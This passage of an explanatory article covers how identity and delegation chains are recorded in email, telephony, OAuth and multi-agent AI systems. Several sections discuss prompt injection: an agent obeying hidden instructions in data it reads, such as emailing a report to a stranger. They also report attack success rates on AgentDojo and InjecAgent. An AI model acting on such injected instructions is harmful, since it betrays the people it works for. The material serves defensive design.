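A random chain ID lets A recognise its own job when C sends it back, but C can't tell from the ID who started the job. To find out, C would have to trust what A and B report about events that C never saw.

A hop counter doesn't identify who sent a packet. A packet that arrives with 54 hops left may have started with 64 and travelled ten hops, or started with 60 and travelled six. The packet also contains a source address, but the sender writes it, and a router can forward the packet by looking only at the destination. Attackers could therefore use a false source address to direct the replies of looping middleboxes at victims who had sent nothing.

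### How much of an email's path to trust

Email provides more evidence in its Received lines, which run from the newest at the top to the oldest. Bernstein considers the most important detail in each line to be the IP address of the machine that delivered the message. Suppose an accountant at the pump manufacturer gets an email that appears to come from the company's bank, with these invented lines:

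```
Received: from relay.pumps.example (192.0.2.10)
  by mail.pumps.example with SMTP; 6 Oct 2026 09:14:08 -0000
Received: from mx.bank.example (203.0.113.77)
  by relay.pumps.example with SMTP; 6 Oct 2026 09:14:05 -0000
Received: from office.bank.example (198.51.100.20)
  by mx.bank.example with SMTP; 6 Oct 2026 09:13:58 -0000
```

The manufacturer runs both servers whose names end in pumps.example, so the accountant can trust the first two lines. The second line records that a machine at 203.0.113.77 connected to the relay at 09:14:05. The name mx.bank.example may be only the name that machine gave. The address is harder to fake than the source address of a single packet, because SMTP is a two-way exchange and the relay sends its replies to that address.

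The third line appears to come from the bank's server, but the machine at 203.0.113.77 could have made it up before contacting the relay. The line is probably genuine if that address belongs to the bank. Otherwise, neither this line nor any below it proves anything.

The reliable part of the record therefore ends with the address of the first outside machine.

Like the accountant, C can check that B contacted it, but it has only B's word that A contacted B.

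### Signed caller identity

SIP requests name the caller in a From field, which the caller's own equipment fills in. Fraudsters use this to display a number the recipient is likely to trust. An IETF working group called Secure Telephone Identity Revisited (STIR) developed a way to sign the caller's number, published as RFC 8224 in 2018. The telephone industry's rules for applying it are called SHAKEN.

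The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the US telecommunications regulator, describes how it works:

1. The provider that puts the call onto an internet-based network records the caller's number and an attestation level. A means that it knows its customer and the customer's right to use the number, B that it knows only the customer, and C that it knows only where the call entered its network.
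2. The provider signs this record and adds it to the SIP request, along with the location of the public key needed to check the signature.
3. The recipient's provider checks the signature and can use the result when it decides whether to block or label the call.

The signature proves that a particular provider made this statement about the number, but not who is speaking or whether the call is honest. The provider also chooses the attestation level itself.

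STIR works only on internet-based networks. Older telephone circuits drop the signature, as they drop a SIP call's hop limit. According to TNS (2025), which sells services to carriers, 86 percent of traffic between the largest US carriers in 2024 was signed, but the signed share between other carriers fell by nearly a quarter. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025) raises the suspicion that some providers use older circuits on purpose, to remove their names from calls they have signed. Of the responses to an FCC consultation summarized in TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, eight mentioned older circuits and five mentioned improper A-level attestations.

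The share of calls that arrived with a signature rose from 38.0 percent in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) to 54.8 percent in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), the highest share the company has recorded. TransNexus sells call-signing software and collects these figures from its customers, so they may not represent the whole network.

The attestation level gives some indication of whether a call is a robocall. In August 2026, robocalls made up 1.6 percent of calls with an A and 7.8 percent of calls with a C, compared with 3.2 percent of all calls. But providers assign the level themselves, and the ten with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71 percent of the calls they signed.

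The FCC believes that some providers don't check the companies that send them calls because they want the revenue. It cites an analysis by the company ZipDX in which 25 carriers accounted for 80 percent of the illegal calls examined, while the FCC's database lists 10,872 providers. Signatures can help identify these carriers, but someone still has to act on the information. In May 2026, the FCC proposed to require specific checks on other providers, set stricter conditions for each attestation level, and forbid providers to accept unsigned SIP calls.

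### One key for every agent

Many companies identify an agent by a key, a secret value that the agent presents to each service it uses. Suppose the manufacturer runs five agents that share one key. The order database logs that the key was used to read 400 records at 10:02, but not which agent used it or which employee asked for the records.

Separate keys would identify the agent that made the call, but not the person who started the chain. King and colleagues therefore require credentials to identify both the agent and the person or organisation it is acting for. Their draft also requires audit logs to include the chain of intermediaries, the time, the resource and the access decision.

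### Earlier agents in an OAuth token

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to a service. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, lets a program exchange one access token for another that it can use at the next service. Suppose Maria, a buyer at the manufacturer, starts the pump job, and A passes B a token for it. B takes this token to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens, and gets a new one to use with C. The main contents of the new token might be:

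```
{
  "aud": "https://c.example",
  "sub": "maria@pumps.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://b.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "https://a.example"
    }
  }
}
```

The `aud` field names the intended recipient, C, and the first `sub` names Maria, whom the agents are acting for. The outer `act` (actor) names B, the agent acting now, and the inner one names A, which acted earlier. Each further exchange can add another layer, with the oldest agent innermost.

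This resembles a path record, but under the standard, C must base access decisions only on the token's top-level contents and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so C may refuse the request because of Maria or B, but not because A was involved.

The rule would also make this list awkward to use for loop detection. If C exchanged the token again to call A, A would find its own name in the list. A could log the repetition, but refusing the request because of it would come close to the kind of decision the standard prohibits.

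King and colleagues want recipients to apply policies based on the full path, which this rule prevents. For example, a recipient might refuse a certain user's request if it came through two particular agents. Their draft also suggests the `act` field as one way to represent delegation, so agents that used the field this way would need additional rules. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, makes the related complaint that existing standards provide no consistent way to represent delegation relationships across different kinds of token.

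The list of actors also depends on the authorization server, because the standard doesn't require A or B to sign their own steps. As Muruaga points out, recording a chain doesn't limit what each agent in it may do. The standard suggests restricting a token's permissions and lifetime, but it doesn't require them to shrink at each exchange.

### A chain in which every agent signs

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that addresses both problems. A policy engine, a program outside the language model, issues a signed token that permits one agent to perform one action on one resource. The token also limits how many calls the agent may make and for how long. An agent can delegate this permission only by signing a new grant for a specific agent in the same session.

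The new grant must keep the same action and resource. It can't allow more calls or expire later than the grant it came from, and it must allow fewer further delegations. Suppose a supervisor agent at the manufacturer delegates permission to read the order database to an analyst agent, which delegates it to a search agent:

| Agent | Who signed its grant | Calls allowed | Expires at | Further delegations |
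|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Policy engine | 10 | 10:01:00 | 3 |
| Analyst | Supervisor | 6 | 10:00:40 | 2 |
| Search agent | Analyst | 2 | 10:00:20 | 1 |

When the search agent tries to read the database, a gateway in front of it works backwards along the chain:

1. It checks the analyst's signature on the search agent's grant and compares the limits with those in the analyst's own grant.
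2. It checks the supervisor's signature on the analyst's grant and compares those limits in the same way.
3. It checks the policy engine's signature on the supervisor's token.

The gateway also confirms that nobody has revoked any of these grants. If any check fails, it refuses the call.

The last column of the table works as a hop limit. The company's policy also limits the depth of delegation between particular types of agent, and the system rejects any request that exceeds that limit. If the search agent tried to give another agent five further delegations, the grant would fail the comparison because the search agent has only one itself. In SIP, by contrast, a device that resets Max-Forwards to 70 looks like an ordinary new caller.

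The limit on calls has the same gap as the budget in *Bounded Agents* when an agent delegates to several others. A supervisor limited to ten calls could sign grants of ten calls each for two analysts, who could then make twenty calls in total unless the gateway also counts their calls against the supervisor's ten.

Most of the evaluation tests whether the system stops an agent from obeying malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. The table shows how often these attacks succeeded in two collections of test cases, AgentDojo and InjecAgent:

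| Test and model | Without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% |

The protection also blocked some legitimate work. Agents' completion rate on tasks without an attack fell by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. The researchers ran each condition only once. They also wrote the test policies themselves, though they did so before the evaluation and didn't change them afterwards.

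There is less evidence about delegation. In two controlled scenarios, the system rejected all nine attempts to exceed a delegated permission or use it in an unrelated session. This is a useful check, but nine attempts devised by the system's developers can't show how well it would withstand a determined attacker. The speed results are encouraging, with a median of about 0.15 milliseconds for a chain of three levels.

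The main limitation for the pump example is that every agent depends on the same trusted policy engine and gateway. A, B and C belong to different companies, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave secure delegation between independently run agents to future work.

### Asking the originator for permission

A2A has a way to reach the originator without identifying them to every agent. If a step exceeds an agent's authority, the agent can pause its task by changing the status to "authorization required". AGNTCY explains that this pause, like a request for input, can pass up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide.

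Suppose B needs permission to pay C $1 for order figures. B pauses its task with a message describing the payment. A then pauses the manufacturer's task and writes a message to Maria, who approves the payment. B never has to learn her name, and she can judge the payment against the report she asked for. But she relies on A to describe B's request accurately.

A2A doesn't define what the approval allows, how long it lasts, what form it takes or how anyone can revoke it. According to the specification, as AGNTCY quotes it, the pause doesn't by itself authorise any operation, and an agent mustn't assume the approval covers later messages in the same task. If B later tries to buy a second set of figures, it can't determine from the protocol whether Maria's approval still applies. The companies would have to settle this in their own software, through the service that issues the credentials, or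 in a shared extension.

### What a signature leaves unproved

If every agent in a delegation chain signs its step, the signatures can prove which key granted authority to which agent, but not that the task still matches what the originator asked for.

Maria might ask agent A for a short report on the European pump market. A delegates the work to B, B asks C for order figures from all major manufacturers, and C asks A for its complete order history. If every agent has permission to make its request, every signature is valid, even though Maria never wanted to share the company's order history. AGNTCY notes that the objective of an A2A task is free text, so no downstream service can check a request against it.

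Muruaga tries to narrow this gap by having the originator declare a session's purpose in advance, including which actions and resources it may involve. When he tested this with agents that an attacker already controlled, the success rate fell from 38.6 to 4.0 percent for destructive attacks and from 90.5 to 12.1 percent for attacks meant to manipulate data or actions. But the check compares kinds of action and names of resources, not meaning, and Muruaga says his system can't determine whether a permitted action is the right one. If the declaration allowed A to share order data, C's request would pass.

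The agents could also pass on Maria's original wording with her signature. A would then receive C's question alongside the request that led to it, and could compare the two. But a language model would probably have to make the comparison, and it could be wrong. B and C would also learn exactly what Maria wanted to know.

Prompt injection makes the word "originator" ambiguous. If B follows an instruction on a web page to email the report to a stranger, a signed chain would still list Maria as the person who started the job, although somebody else wrote the instruction. AgentCap addresses part of this by tracking where important details came from. For example, it can reject a payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text. This works only for the details and sources that the policy's author has marked.

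A signed chain also fails when an agent uses its own credentials. C may have an ordinary customer account with the manufacturer that lets it query A at any time. If C uses this account for B's job, A receives a valid request with an accurate record, but the record starts with C and shows no sign of B or Maria.

This can happen even within AgentCap. Agents may send each other information without delegating any authority, and the recipient then acts under its own permissions. If the search agent asked another agent that already had access to the database, the chain would begin with that second agent. To prevent this, an agent would have to link every incoming request to the actions it takes as a result, which is the same copying that a chain ID requires.

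### How much of the chain to reveal

King and colleagues require that agents further down the chain can see the original requester and every intermediary, so B would have to tell C that the manufacturer wants a report on industrial pumps. C may also supply the manufacturer's competitors, who would want to know that the manufacturer is studying the market. B would also rather not reveal its suppliers to A.

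Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, offer a compromise. Their IETF draft lets a company choose how much of the chain the next recipient can see:

| What the recipient sees | Example in the draft |
|---|---|
| Every agent that has acted so far | An emergency change to critical infrastructure |
| A selection of them in order, or none | A regulated review of a merger |
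| Only the agent acting now | A bank's processing of wire payments |

For each of these options, the company can also choose between two kinds of evidence. In the "declared" version, recipients rely on the authorization server to keep an accurate chain. In the "verified" version, each agent signs its step, and the token carries a cryptographic value that depends on all the earlier steps. If somebody has kept the signed steps, an auditor can later use them to check what happened.

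All versions keep the same identifier throughout the job. If B chose to reveal only the current agent, A would see C's name but not B's when the question came back, but it could still recognise the job from the identifier. The identifier makes loops detectable without disclosing the path, like the random marks in the CDN-Loop field. However, two vendors could compare their logs and use the identifier to work out that they had served the same job.

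Hiding the path also limits the decisions a recipient can make. If A's owner refuses to share data in response to requests that have passed through a certain competitor, A needs to see the part of the chain where the competitor would appear. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that revealing only the current agent isn't enough for such decisions. The draft also doesn't define how to merge branches, so an auditor would have to piece together a forked job from several tokens. It expires on December 17, 2026 unless its authors renew it.

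A pseudonym can protect the originator in a similar way. The IETF advises companies to include as little personal data in tokens as possible, and mentions anonymous or pseudonymous users as an option. C could see that two requests came from the same customer without learning that she was Maria. The service that issued the pseudonym could identify her if a dispute arose, so she would have to trust it to keep her name secret until then.

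The telephone industry has another method, traceback, which doesn't require a call to carry its whole path. When investigators suspect that a call is illegal, they ask each provider in turn where the call came from, using information such as STIR signatures. Agent vendors could do the same by logging which incoming task led to each outgoing one. If C's question caused a dispute, A could ask C who had sent the job, and C would name B for that job alone.

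Traceback works only if providers respond, as the FCC points out, so vendors would probably have to promise in their contracts to keep logs and answer questions. It also comes too late to stop a payment or recover data that A has already released. Before acting on a request for payment or data, A could ask for proof that the originator approved it, even if A accepts a pseudonym for routine questions.
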